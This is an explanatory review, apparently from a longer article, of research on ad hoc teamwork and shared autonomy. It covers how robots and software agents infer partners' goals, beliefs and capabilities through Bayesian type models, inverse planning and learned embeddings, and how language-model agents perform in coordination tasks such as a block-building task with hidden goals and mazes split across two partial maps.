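# Ad hoc teamwork and shared autonomy: how machines infer and influence the hidden states of human partners

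## What are ad hoc teamwork and shared autonomy, and what problem do they share?

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with a partner without having trained together or agreed on a plan. Research on it began with teams of software agents and soccer-playing robots. In shared autonomy, a person and an algorithm jointly control one machine, usually a robot. Research on this began with the remote control of robot arms and wheelchairs. In both, a machine's success depends on a partner whose aims and habits it cannot observe.

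A person uses a joystick to steer a table-clearing robot arm towards the bottle on the left. The robot's software rates the bottle on the right as the better one to pick up, perhaps because the left one is too heavy or because the robot is less certain of its position. The joystick signal gives the robot a direction, but not the person's reason for choosing that bottle or whether they would mind taking the other one. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment built around this situation. A new cook faces a similar problem in a kitchen where the others have worked together for years and nobody has explained who fetches the plates or who watches the pots. The newcomer watches, guesses and picks up a job, and the others start to adjust to what the newcomer does.

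In each case the partner (the human or artificial teammate that the machine does not control) has a hidden state, which is anything that drives behaviour but that nobody can observe directly, such as a goal, a belief about the world, an ability or a readiness to change. The machine has to infer this state from what the partner does, but its own actions change what the partner does next. If the arm drifts to the right, the person may push harder to the left or may give way. Either reaction is evidence that the machine would not have had if the arm had simply followed the person's commands.

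### Ad hoc teamwork

*Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenges researchers to create an agent (a program or robot that chooses its own actions) able to "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every member can contribute. Its opening example involves only people. A cyclist falls in a park in a foreign country, and several strangers run to help. They all want the same outcome but have no plan. Somebody should call an ambulance and somebody should check the victim's breathing, but no one knows who has a phone or first-aid training, and they do not all speak the same language.

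The challenge came with a test for comparing two candidate agents. The evaluator randomly picks a task and a team that can already do it to a minimum standard, then removes a random member and puts each candidate in the empty place in turn. After many repetitions, the candidate whose teams have the higher total score is the better ad hoc partner. Nobody redesigns the rest of the team around the newcomer, so a candidate that works well only with agents like itself will do badly.

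*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) reduces the problem to three assumptions. The first is no prior coordination, meaning that the agent has had no chance to assign roles, agree on signals or train with its partners before the task begins. It may still bring general knowledge, for example from an expert who has met these partners before, and the partners may know one another well. Another assumption is that the team shares a common objective. Members can also have their own aims if these don't conflict with the shared one, as when a footballer has a bonus for scoring goals.

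The survey's other assumption, "no control over teammates", still allows the agent to influence its partners. The agent cannot change how a partner communicates or learns, or change the partner's policy, which is the rule that determines what the partner does, or the probability of each action, in each situation. But the partner may respond to the agent's actions according to its existing policy. For example, if a driver always brakes when another car cuts in, a car can make the driver brake by cutting in, without changing the driver's policy.

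Stone and colleagues describe a game, which Stone and Sarit Kraus had analysed, where this sort of influence can help the team. A teacher and a learner take turns at a slot machine with three arms, and both contribute to one total. The teacher knows the average payoff of every arm and may pull any of them. The learner may pull only the two poorer arms, doesn't know their averages at the start, and always picks the one with the better average so far. The teacher can't change this crude rule, but it can influence the results the learner sees. Alone, the teacher would pull the best arm every time. With a learner watching, it can be worth pulling a poorer arm and accepting a lower expected payoff that round, because the result may steer the learner away from the worse of its two options for the rest of the game.

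Mirsky and colleagues divide the agent's job into four subtasks:

- representing knowledge about the environment, the agent's own abilities and the partners it might meet;
- modelling the current partners, for instance by sorting each into one of several types, where a type is a hypothesised partner policy;
- selecting actions in the light of that model, by planning ahead or by choosing among ready-made policies;
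- adapting when new information arrives about the partners, the environment or the task.

Much of the research they reviewed addresses only some of these. They also found that, with a notable exception, methods of the time were not designed for partners who adapt in return. That is a serious gap if the partner is a person, since people usually change their behavior while a partner is still learning how to work with them.

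### Shared autonomy

Controlling a robot arm directly, with every command sent straight to the motors, is tedious. A joystick is noisy and moves the arm in only a few ways at a time, so the user must keep switching between modes, such as one for shifting the hand and another for turning the wrist. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015) describe shared autonomy as the remedy, in which user input and robot autonomy are combined to control the robot and reach a goal. The rule that combines them is called arbitration. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of assistive technology, describes arbitration as central to these systems but hard to design, because too little machine help leaves the user with a heavy workload and too much erodes the user's sense of control.

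Shared autonomy differs structurally from ordinary teamwork mainly in what the person's actions do. In the 2015 model, the machine uses the joystick input only as an observation from which to infer the goal, and only the robot's action moves the arm. Nikolaidis and colleagues compare this with a person and a robot carrying a table together. If the two pull in opposite directions with equal force, the table stays where it is, so even a robot designed purely to finish fast has to take a stubborn partner into account. The joystick user can't block the robot in this way. Suppose the reward, which is the number the machine's policy should maximise, depends only on the bottle, with 11 for the right one and 10 for the left, as in their experiment. The robot would then do the task as well as possible by choosing the right bottle and ignoring the user's input.

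Designers therefore have to make the machine's objective account for what the user wants. Javdani and colleagues let the robot's cost function depend on the user's input, so that the designer can penalise actions that depart from the command; earlier work had suggested that users prefer to keep control. Nikolaidis and colleagues penalise the robot when it appears to pursue a different goal from the person's. They also drop the earlier model's assumption that the user has picked the right goal, since people sometimes choose unstable grasps or stack a heavy object on a fragile one. When the machine may disagree about the goal, the size of the penalty determines how much task performance it will give up to follow the person's wishes. The designer has to choose that size, because better inference cannot determine it.

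Usage is looser than these definitions suggest. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) extend "shared autonomy" to human-robot teams, such as a person who wraps gift boxes while a robot stamps other boxes. In their equations, both parties' actions change the state of the world. For a single arm under joint control, this is mostly a change of notation, and they note that the old and new formulations become identical once the equations are linearised. A machine that adds its own velocity to the user's can still cancel the user's, so the important question is whether the algorithm can override the person, however the equations describe the person's input.

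### Beliefs, conventions and a game with ten levers

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a small game that illustrates most of the concepts both fields rely on. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They earn one point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no labels, so the strangers can do no better than pick at random, which earns 0.1 points on average.

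Two players who had met beforehand could have agreed on any lever and earned the full point every time. Their agreement would be a convention, which is one of several workable ways to coordinate and succeeds only if both partners follow it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. According to *Convention for One* (2026), his 1969 account identifies conventions as arbitrary patterns of behaviour that solve coordination problems within a group. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would work just as well if everyone did it.

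Suppose one lever is now worth 0.9 points while the other nine are still worth 1. Nothing distinguishes those nine from one another, so two strangers who both aim for a full point will choose the same lever about one time in nine and average roughly 0.11 points. The 0.9-point lever is unique, so two players who both realize they can coordinate on it will choose it and score 0.9.

The calculation changes when the agent knows something about its partner. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible hidden states, revised as evidence arrives. Suppose an agent believes with probability *p* that its partner always pulls one particular full-value lever, and with probability 1 − *p* that its partner always pulls the 0.9 lever. Pulling that full-value lever earns *p* on average, and pulling the 0.9 lever earns 0.9 × (1 − *p*). The best response, meaning the policy that earns the most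 given what the partner does, is the full-value lever when *p* is above about 0.47 and the 0.9 lever when it is below. Near that point, a small change in the agent's belief can change which lever it should pull.

The lever game lasts one move. For tasks that unfold over time, researchers in both fields often use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward at each step. It also specifies the possible observations and the probability of each one in each state. Because part of the state is hidden, the machine acts on a belief about it. The machine updates this belief after every observation, usually by Bayes' rule, which shifts probability towards the hypotheses that make the partner's observed actions most likely. In Javdani and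 colleagues' 2015 model, the robot's position is known, the person's goal is hidden, and the joystick inputs are the observations.

A mixed-observability Markov decision process, or MOMDP, is a POMDP that separates visible variables from hidden ones. Ong, Png and colleagues (2009), in *POMDPs for robotic tasks with mixed observability*, proposed it for robots because a robot often knows part of its situation exactly, and a belief over only the rest is more compact. Nikolaidis and colleagues' model of the bottle task has 520 states, but the arm's position and recent actions are visible, so the belief has to cover only ten combinations of the person's two possible goals and five levels of adaptability. Adaptability, written α, is the probability that the person switches to the strategy the robot appears to follow. With α in the model, the person's goal is no longer fixed, because the robot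 can change it by moving its arm.

### Joint training and zero-shot coordination

Joint multi-agent training is one of two close relatives of ad hoc teamwork. One designer controls every agent and trains them as a team, usually by reinforcement learning, in which agents improve by trial and error from reward. The most common version is self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Hu and colleagues tried self-play on the second lever game. Their agents learned to earn the full point with the partners they had trained with, but failed completely in cross-play, a test that pairs agents from separate training runs, because each run had settled on its own lever.

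Zero-shot coordination starts from that failure. Hu and colleagues picture several firms whose self-driving cars will meet in unfamiliar traffic. The firms cannot agree on how their cars will behave in each situation, but they can agree on a general training method, and the problem is which one to choose. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) keeps this definition, in which agents may share a learning rule that is not specific to any game and then meet without prior communication and without adapting. Frontier language models still struggle under these conditions, even in very small games.

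Researchers draw the boundary between zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork differently. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. Hu and colleagues stress two differences. An ad hoc teammate typically learns about its partners during play, whereas a zero-shot agent's policy is fixed beforehand, and a zero-shot agent needs to work only with partners prepared for the same test. The second difference is probably the important one for human partners, because people have not run a training algorithm. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, therefore place play with humans under ad hoc teamwork. A high score among agents trained by one method is weak evidence of how well an agent will play with humans.

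The phrase "ad hoc" also causes confusion. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026), a review of 53 papers, uses it for a team that assembles for a particular event and then disbands. An emergency crew whose members have drilled together for years can fit that description, but it is not an ad hoc team in Stone's sense.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Two games recur throughout this research. The first is a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and deliver it, which earns each cook a reward of 20. At each step, a cook moves in one of four directions, stands still, or interacts with whatever is in front of it. The experiments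 score each pair over 400 steps. The difficulty comes from the floor plan. One kitchen is so cramped that the cooks collide, and another is split so that neither cook can serve a soup alone.

Because the cooks share a score, one cook's wrong expectations about the other can hurt them both. By contrast, in a two-player contest such as chess, an opponent who plays worse than expected can only help. Carroll and colleagues give a toy example of the cooperative case, in which an agent picks the branch worth 8 on the assumption that its partner will also play perfectly. The partner does not, and the pair gets 1, the worst result available.

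Hanabi is a cooperative card game for two to five players, who see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck holds 50 cards in five colours, and the team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint that points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in another player's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack recovers a token. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero; otherwise the team scores a point for every card in the stacks, up to 25.

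Hints are too scarce to identify every card, so good players also consider why their partner chose a particular hint. A player told only that a card is red may infer that it is safe to play, because their partner would have had little reason to mention it otherwise. Once players share this convention, they can also learn from not receiving a hint. People can work some of this out with strangers by considering the reasons for a partner's actions. Agents that train together often develop private codes instead. Carroll and colleagues cite a pair that used the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was playable. Such codes work extremely well within a team that shares them, and Dizdarević and colleagues report that one self-play method averaged 24.61 points out of 25. In 2025, they still described cooperation with unfamiliar partners, especially humans, as unsolved.

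## How can a machine infer what a partner wants, believes or can do?

A machine that joins an unfamiliar partner usually has little information about the partner except its actions. The most common approach in ad hoc teamwork is to list some possible types of partner in advance and find which one best predicts those actions. The idea comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967 to analyse games whose players lack information about one another. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) lets a type's actions depend on the whole history of the interaction, so a type can describe almost any behaviour, including that of a partner who learns or retaliates.

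### Turning actions into a belief

Suppose a robot cook in the Overcooked kitchen considers three possible types of partner. A supplier mostly carries onions to the pot, a generalist does whichever job is nearest, and a server mostly handles plates. The robot has no reason to favour any of them, so its prior (the belief it starts with) gives each a probability of one third. Then the partner fetches an onion. The probability of that action is 0.8 for a supplier, 0.4 for a generalist and 0.1 for a server. Bayes' rule multiplies each type's prior by this probability, called the likelihood, and divides by the total so that the results add up to one. The equal priors cancel, so the supplier's new probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1), or about 0.62. If the partner fetches another onion, and the types' predictions stay the same, the robot repeats the calculation with its new belief as the prior.

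| Type | Prior | Probability of fetching an onion | Belief after one onion | Belief after two onions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | 0.33 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Generalist | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Server | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The probability that the partner is of type θ, given the history H so far, is Pr(θ | H) = L(H | θ) P(θ) / Σ L(H | θ′) P(θ′). Here P is the prior, and L(H | θ) is the product of the probabilities of the partner's actions under type θ. The sum runs over every type on the list.

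The robot then has to act on this belief. Suppose fetching a plate earns the team 10 points if the partner is a supplier, 6 if a generalist and 0 if a server, while carrying an onion earns 2, 5 and 10. Before the partner acts, carrying an onion is slightly better on average, at 5.7 points against 5.3. After the partner carries one onion, fetching a plate is worth 8.0 points on average and carrying an onion 3.5, so the robot should switch to fetching a plate.

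*A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2015) introduces Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination (HBA), a general algorithm that adds planning ahead to this calculation. For each action open to the agent, HBA evaluates every response the types predict, the state that would follow, the belief the agent would then hold and the best action from there, and repeats this for later steps. It weights each possible future by its probability and picks the action with the highest expected return. The number of futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so practical versions look only a few steps ahead or sample some of the possibilities.

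An expert can write the types that HBA uses, or a program can extract them from records of earlier partners. In *Making Friends on the Fly*, Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues used records, with an algorithm called PLASTIC that has two versions. PLASTIC-Model learns a model of each past teammate's behaviour and uses those models to plan during the task. PLASTIC-Policy learns in advance a policy for playing with each past team, then chooses among these policies by deciding which past team the current one resembles. Mirsky and colleagues explain that it takes the latest change in the state of the game, finds the most similar moment in its records of each past team, and checks how close the outcome then was to the outcome now. PLASTIC-Policy copes better with large or continuous worlds such as a football pitch, while PLASTIC-Model is more useful when familiar kinds of player appear in a new combination.

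Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC with more than 40 unfamiliar teams in a pursuit game and seven in simulated robot soccer. The algorithm assumes new teammates resemble old ones in some way. Independent developers wrote these teams without trying to make them alike, but PLASTIC still found similarities it could use. However, all the teammates were programs, and the agent already had information about how the games worked.

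Albrecht and colleagues ran HBA on 78 small two-player games with ten types, always including the partner's true type. HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds. The prior still affected HBA's long-run payoffs, because different priors led to different opening moves, and a partner who was also learning responded to those moves. By the time HBA had found the right type, the two players could already have settled into a poor pattern of play.

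### Partners who match none of the types

The robot can become confident in a type even when the partner's true type is not on its list. After two onions, its belief in the supplier type is 0.79, whatever the partner's true type. If the partner is really an unlisted type that fetches an onion 70% of the time, regardless of what the robot does or how full the pot is, the belief in the supplier type reaches 0.99 after 30 actions, 21 of them trips for onions. Albrecht and colleagues write that such beliefs "are no measure of truth". They only compare the listed types with one another, so a high probability may only mean that the other types fit even worse.

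How much a mistaken belief about a partner matters depends on how the agent acts on it. In one of Albrecht and colleagues' examples, an agent must choose the same action as a partner who alternates between left and right. If the agent considers two types of partner, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right, each type's predictions are wrong about half the time, but the agent still soon matches its partner. If the only type it considers alternates in the opposite order, the agent picks the wrong side every time and always expects the next attempt to succeed.

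Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's tests suggest that rough types can be good enough. In their game, players with different skill levels collect food on a grid, and some food takes several players to lift. HBA considered four simple types of partner, all of which could see the whole grid. The real partners could see only part of it, and some used learning rules that none of the four types included. HBA was still more than twice as efficient as three learning algorithms that started without types. It completed 83% of games, compared with 73 to 75% for the other algorithms, while six human players completed all of theirs.

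An agent can also test a type on its own instead of only comparing it with others. Albrecht and colleagues propose generating sequences of actions from the type and checking whether the partner's real sequence would be unusual among them. If so, the agent rejects the type and can try a new list of types or fall back on a cautious strategy. It could instead add a model that learns the partner's behaviour from scratch, although two such models made no significant difference in the food-collecting game.

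Bayes' rule can also fail when a partner changes type. The likelihood is a product, so a single action that is impossible for a type reduces that type's probability to zero permanently, even if the partner later starts behaving exactly like it. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy replaced the product with a sum that gives recent actions more weight. With a partner that switched type every 10 to 20 steps, this version did as well as one that always knew the correct type. But a sum can fail to settle on the correct type even when the partner never changes. If a partner always does A, and the list contains both "always A" and "A or B at random", an unweighted sum gives "always A" a probability of only two thirds however long the agent watches, whereas the product converges on certainty.

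HBA is one of the few methods of this kind that researchers have tested with many people. At a public science exhibition in 2012, 427 visitors played 20 rounds of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or Rock-Paper-Scissors against HBA or another algorithm. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy gave HBA a few simple types and allowed for people switching between them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, HBA earned about as much as the other algorithm, but the two players' combined payoff was higher. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, HBA won more often. This shows that a short list of types can capture something about how people play very simple games. But neither game is a shared task, and in Rock-Paper-Scissors one player's gain is the other's loss.

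### Inferring goals and beliefs

Inverse planning avoids the work of writing a complete type for every possible partner. It needs only a list of possible goals and the assumption that people pursue their goals fairly rationally. The machine works out how well each action would serve each goal, treats better actions as more probable, and then applies Bayes' rule as before.

A common formula makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the value of the action for a given goal and β describes how reliably the person chooses the better option. In the bottle task, suppose a joystick push towards the correct bottle is worth two units more than a push towards the wrong one. With β at 1, a push to the left has a probability of 0.88 if the person wants the left bottle and 0.12 if they want the right one. With β at 0.1, the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so the same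 push is almost no evidence of which bottle they want. Mirsky and colleagues describe a related method for ad hoc teams, which judges each task the partner might be doing by how inefficient their behaviour would be if that were the task. Developers can also use a language model to guess the goal from a description of what the partner did.

Inverse planning can mistake a person's errors for preferences. Someone who wants a cup may open a cupboard that contains only plates. A machine that assumes they know where everything is will infer that they want a plate. Adding the person's beliefs to the hidden state fixes this example, because the machine can then consider that the person wants a cup and thinks the cups are in that cupboard. But more explanations then fit every action, so the machine may have to wait until the person closes the cupboard and tries the next one.

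The partner may also have beliefs about the machine. One way to model these is in levels: a level-0 partner ignores everyone else, a level-1 partner expects others to be at level 0, and so on. Chandrasekaran, Doshi and colleagues (2014) show in *Team Behavior in Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* that modelling partners this way can prevent cooperation. In their example, two agents can each collect 15 points alone, or meet on a less valuable square and earn 40 between them. Level-0 agents go for the 15. A level-1 agent expects its partner to do that, so it does the same, and the total stays at 30 however many levels are added. To fix this, they let the level-0 agents learn by trial and error, so that these agents could discover that meeting earns more.

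### Learning types from data

A machine can learn its own description of partners, without anyone having to list their possible types or goals. LIAM (Papoudakis and colleagues, 2021) uses two neural networks. One turns what the agent can observe into an embedding, a short list of numbers, and the other is trained to reconstruct the partner's behaviour from it. Xing, Gu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Controlling Type Confounding in Ad Hoc Teamwork with Instance-wise Teammate Feedback Rectification* that similar behaviours get similar embeddings, which the agent's policy uses to choose a response. But training requires records of what partners did, and new partners must resemble those in the records closely enough for the embedding to be informative.

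Grouping partners by similarity carries another risk, which Xing and colleagues call type confounding. In their example, a pet boarder tries two methods of looking after cats. The first pleases 600 out of 1,000 owners and the second only 500, yet the second works better for both kittens and adult cats. This could happen if the boarder mostly used the first method on adult cats, which were easier to please with either method. Similarly, an agent that practises different responses on different mixtures of partners can identify a partner's type correctly and still choose the response that is worse for everyone of that type. More data of the same kind does not help, so Xing and colleagues reweight the training data to correct for the differences in mixture.

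In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) combined embeddings with types in a system called TALENTS. They recorded artificial agents playing a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and orders that expire, and trained a network to predict each agent's next actions. They then grouped the network's embeddings into clusters, each representing a strategy, and trained their agent with simulated partners drawn from every cluster. When playing with a stranger, TALENTS treats the partner as a member of whichever cluster has best predicted the partner's actions so far.

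TALENTS uses a method called fixed share to keep up with people who change strategy. After every update, it takes a small share of the total belief and spreads it evenly over all the clusters, so that belief in any one strategy never drops too low to recover. With a share of 10%, the robot cook's belief of 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01 would become 0.74, 0.21 and 0.04. When Li and colleagues swapped the partner for a different one halfway through a game, a version without fixed share stayed with the old strategy and its score dropped.

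Li and colleagues recruited 119 people online, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of two alternatives, and people rated TALENTS as more fluent and trustworthy than the simpler alternative. This is better evidence than a test with artificial partners alone. But in the earlier simulations, TALENTS averaged only 28 points in a divided kitchen where each cook has to keep to a fixed role, while an agent that had learned one response to a varied population averaged 70. Li and colleagues suspect that being ready for many kinds of partner is a handicap when the task allows only one division of labour.

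Many methods also depend on information that a real machine may not have, such as the complete state of the world or a record of each teammate's actions. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) is designed to work without either. Its agent practises with each known team on each known task and records only its own actions and the small part of the world it can see. A neural network with a memory then learns to identify the team and task from these records. During a new game, the network updates the probability of each combination of team and task at every step, and the agent uses these probabilities to blend the policies it learned for each one. Someone still has to label the practice games with the correct team and task.

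Ribeiro and colleagues ran 12,544 trials, including those of comparison agents, in two grid games with up to 970,200 states. They scored each agent on a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for an original member of the team, and counted anything above 0.90 as near-optimal. One version of RecBayes reached this level in 10 of 12 settings and another in 11. The scale is generous because random actions do so badly. In one setting, the agent scored 0.94 but took about 34 steps to finish a task that the original teammate finished in nine. The published version of *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2026) presents the method as a step towards teams that include people, but the experiments used only artificial teams, and the agent had practised with each of them.

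### Cannot, will not or made a mistake

A person who leaves a heavy box for a robot may be unable to lift it, or may think the robot should carry it while they work on something else. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that the difference matters because an ability carries over to the next task, whereas a strategy may not. Their method describes a partner as a list of yes-or-no capabilities, such as whether they can chop or pick up objects in the kitchen. After each task, it draws 500 possible lists, simulates how the pair would have acted under each one, and keeps the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. It treats the partner as having a capability if most of the remaining lists include it.

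In a simulated household with 20 capabilities, the estimates of what the partner could do were almost perfect after five tasks. Inference was harder in Overcooked because there are many sensible ways to make the same dish. Knowing what a partner can do rules out some plans but doesn't show which of the others they will choose. The robot assigned its simulated partner fewer impossible jobs, but for two of the three kinds of partner, its plans clashed with the partner's about as often as before.

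This problem was worse with human participants. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games in which 15 participants each worked with an assistant that followed a fixed policy, while the game prevented the participants from doing certain things. The researchers ran the inference afterwards on the recordings, so the assistant never used the estimates. The original method got between 46% and 75% of the capabilities wrong, largely because people rarely followed the single plan it had simulated. A second version compares each list with up to 50 plans and accepts the list if any of them comes close. This lowered the error to between 27% and 39%, which is still not very accurate. In one condition, participants lacked three of the ten capabilities, so assuming that they could do everything would have got 30% of the capabilities wrong, about the same as the improved method's 29%.

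More observation helps only if the possible explanations for a partner's behavior predict different actions. If the robot always takes the heavy box, a partner who can't lift it will behave the same as one who would rather not. The robot can plan well then without knowing which kind of partner it has. The difference matters when the robot is busy elsewhere and somebody has to move the box.

### When is it worth testing or asking?

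The robot could find out whether the person can lift the box by leaving it and watching what happens, or by asking. Both have drawbacks, and decision theory can be used to calculate how much the answer is worth. Suppose the robot believes there is a 60% chance that the person can lift the box. Leaving it gains 10 points if they can and loses 5 if they can't, while carrying it gains 5 for certain. Leaving it is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4 points on average, so without more information the robot should carry it. If the robot knew the answer, it would leave the box when the person can lift it and carry it when they can't, which averages 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. A completely reliable answer is therefore worth 8 − 5 = 3 points, and the robot should ask if the interruption loses fewer points than that. A test that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth only 1.6 points.

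Asking has no value if no answer would change what the robot does, for example if carrying the box gained 11 points. It is worth more when the pair will work together for longer, because the robot can reuse the answer. A question has an advantage over a test because the person can explain that they can lift the box but have a sore back today. But they may misjudge their own strength or get tired of being asked.

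HBA makes this sort of calculation automatically, because its planning includes how each action would change its belief. If it plans only a few steps ahead, it can miss later benefits, and it cannot assign any value to discovering a type that is not on its list. Other agents learn from experience when a probing action is useful.

Testing a partner can also change how it behaves. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the partner cooperates as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, the partner stops cooperating forever with a probability of either 10% or 50%, depending on the partner's type. The agent can learn about the type only by defecting, but it doesn't need to know the type to keep the partner cooperating. If both types are equally likely, one defection has a 30% chance of ending the cooperation permanently, and the agent still cannot be certain of the type afterward.

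## Do language-model agents understand the partners they work with?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could make it easier to infer a partner's hidden state. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that specifying models of partners has historically taken a lot of engineering. A language model has learned from a vast amount of text about how people behave, so it can suggest likely goals and actions even in an unfamiliar kitchen. If someone opens a cupboard full of plates, a robot using the model can also ask whether they want a cup, rather than wait for them to try the next cupboard.

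For an agent, knowing when to ask its user a question is harder than forming the question. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that organises a user's busy week. It has to distinguish lasting preferences from temporary constraints and notice when the user's priorities change. Checking every decision with the user would save them little work, but an assistant that never checks may cancel an important meeting. To decide when to check, it needs to estimate how reliable its interpretation of the user's wishes is.

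Theory of mind is the attribution of mental states, such as beliefs and goals, to others. In a classic test, a character puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves the room, and somebody else moves it. Predicting where the character will look requires separating what the character believes from what is true. Language models have done well on tests of this kind, but according to Mirsky and colleagues their results depend on how the task is worded. Unlike a test, joint work also requires the agent to notice unprompted that its partner's belief matters, keep track of it over many steps, revise it and act on it. A model can give a plausible account of what someone wants and still fail to do any of this.

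### Inferring the goal of a construction partner

*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps an explicit belief about the partner's goal and uses a language model to update it. A person and a robot arm sit on opposite sides of a small grid and take turns placing nine coloured blocks. Each has a private picture of how the finished structure should look from their side. They succeed if they use every block and the structure matches both pictures.

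The robot initially assigns a probability of 25% to each of four pictures that the person might have as a goal. For each picture, the language model generates actions that a person with that goal would plausibly take. It then compares these actions with what the person has done so far and uses the closeness of the match as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. This is inverse planning, except that actions generated by the language model replace a separate calculation of the best actions for every goal.

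The robot uses the updated belief to plan and to talk. It first chooses an intermediate goal, then a block and a position. The person can suggest a placement aloud, and the robot can accept it, propose a change or ask for clarification. Before the robot moves, an ordinary program checks that the block is available, fits in the free space and has support underneath. If the move fails, the language model receives the reason and tries again.

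Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. With the full system, which ran on GPT-5.4 nano, they needed 5.2 steps on average, compared with 6.4 when the robot did not infer their goal. Everyone finished the task with both versions. The third version used a policy learned through self-play, and four of the five gave up on it in frustration. Average trust scores were 68.6 before the experiment, 84.9 with the full system, 81.1 without goal inference and 57.1 with the self-play policy.

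The advantage over the self-play policy is large even for such a small study, but the advantage of goal inference is only 1.2 steps among five people. The system's belief in the correct picture rose on average, although the system updated it only twice per task and the correct picture was always on its list. In simulations, two self-play agents finished all ten games, in five steps on average, while two language-model agents finished only six of ten within the 15-step limit. Since the human participants finished every game with the same kind of language-model agent, they probably did much of the coordinating themselves.

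### Solving a maze with half a map

In the construction task, both partners can see every block on the grid. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested pairs of language-model agents on a task in which each partner sees only part of a six-by-six maze. Each agent has a map with about half the squares hidden, and the two maps together show the whole maze. The agents must find a route through it. They can write whatever they like to each other, but they must agree on every move and have at most 50 turns. A pair that reaches the goal scores 1. A pair that stops three steps short on an eight-step route scores five eighths, or about 0.63.

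Thirty-two models first attempted mazes alone. With the whole map, about half the models succeeded almost every time. When each model received the two partial copies of the map instead, about a third did significantly worse, which shows that combining the copies is difficult in itself. Each model then worked with another instance of itself, and nearly all scored lower than they had alone with the same information.

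| Model paired with itself | Average score | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.99 | 97% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.90 | 82% |
| o3 | 0.88 | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Grok 3 | 0.41 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.39 | 1% |

GPT-4.1 mini could solve mazes of this kind alone, so its worse result in a pair reflects a problem with working together. But even among these models, which all date from 2025 or earlier, GPT-5 did almost as well in a pair as alone, and its few failures came from the software that extracted the route from the conversation. That software also lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score because it could not handle pairs that split up to explore separately.

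Many pairs failed because they never agreed on how to describe the maze. In one game between two copies of Grok 3, one agent gave coordinates row first and the other read them column first. The start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order, so the second agent had no early sign of the mistake. By contrast, o3 opened by defining its coordinates, describing its map and asking for the missing squares. Pairs that did more of this usually scored higher.

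Pairs of o3 and GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, partly because o3 then copied its partner's vaguer style. A single opening message from o3 helped GPT-4.1 mini considerably, even when another copy of GPT-4.1 mini then replaced o3. When it wrote that message, o3 had seen only half the map, so it could not have given away the route. This suggests that the weaker model could often do the task once it had a shared description to work from.

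### Observing a partner or predicting it

*Observe, Share, or Predict?* (Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues, 2026) separated three things that might help an agent cooperate: seeing what its partner is doing, sharing knowledge about objects, and predicting the partner's next action. A simulated robot and a simulated human carried out 1,000 household tasks, such as moving plates from a dining table to the kitchen. The same language model controlled both, through separate planners that could not exchange messages.

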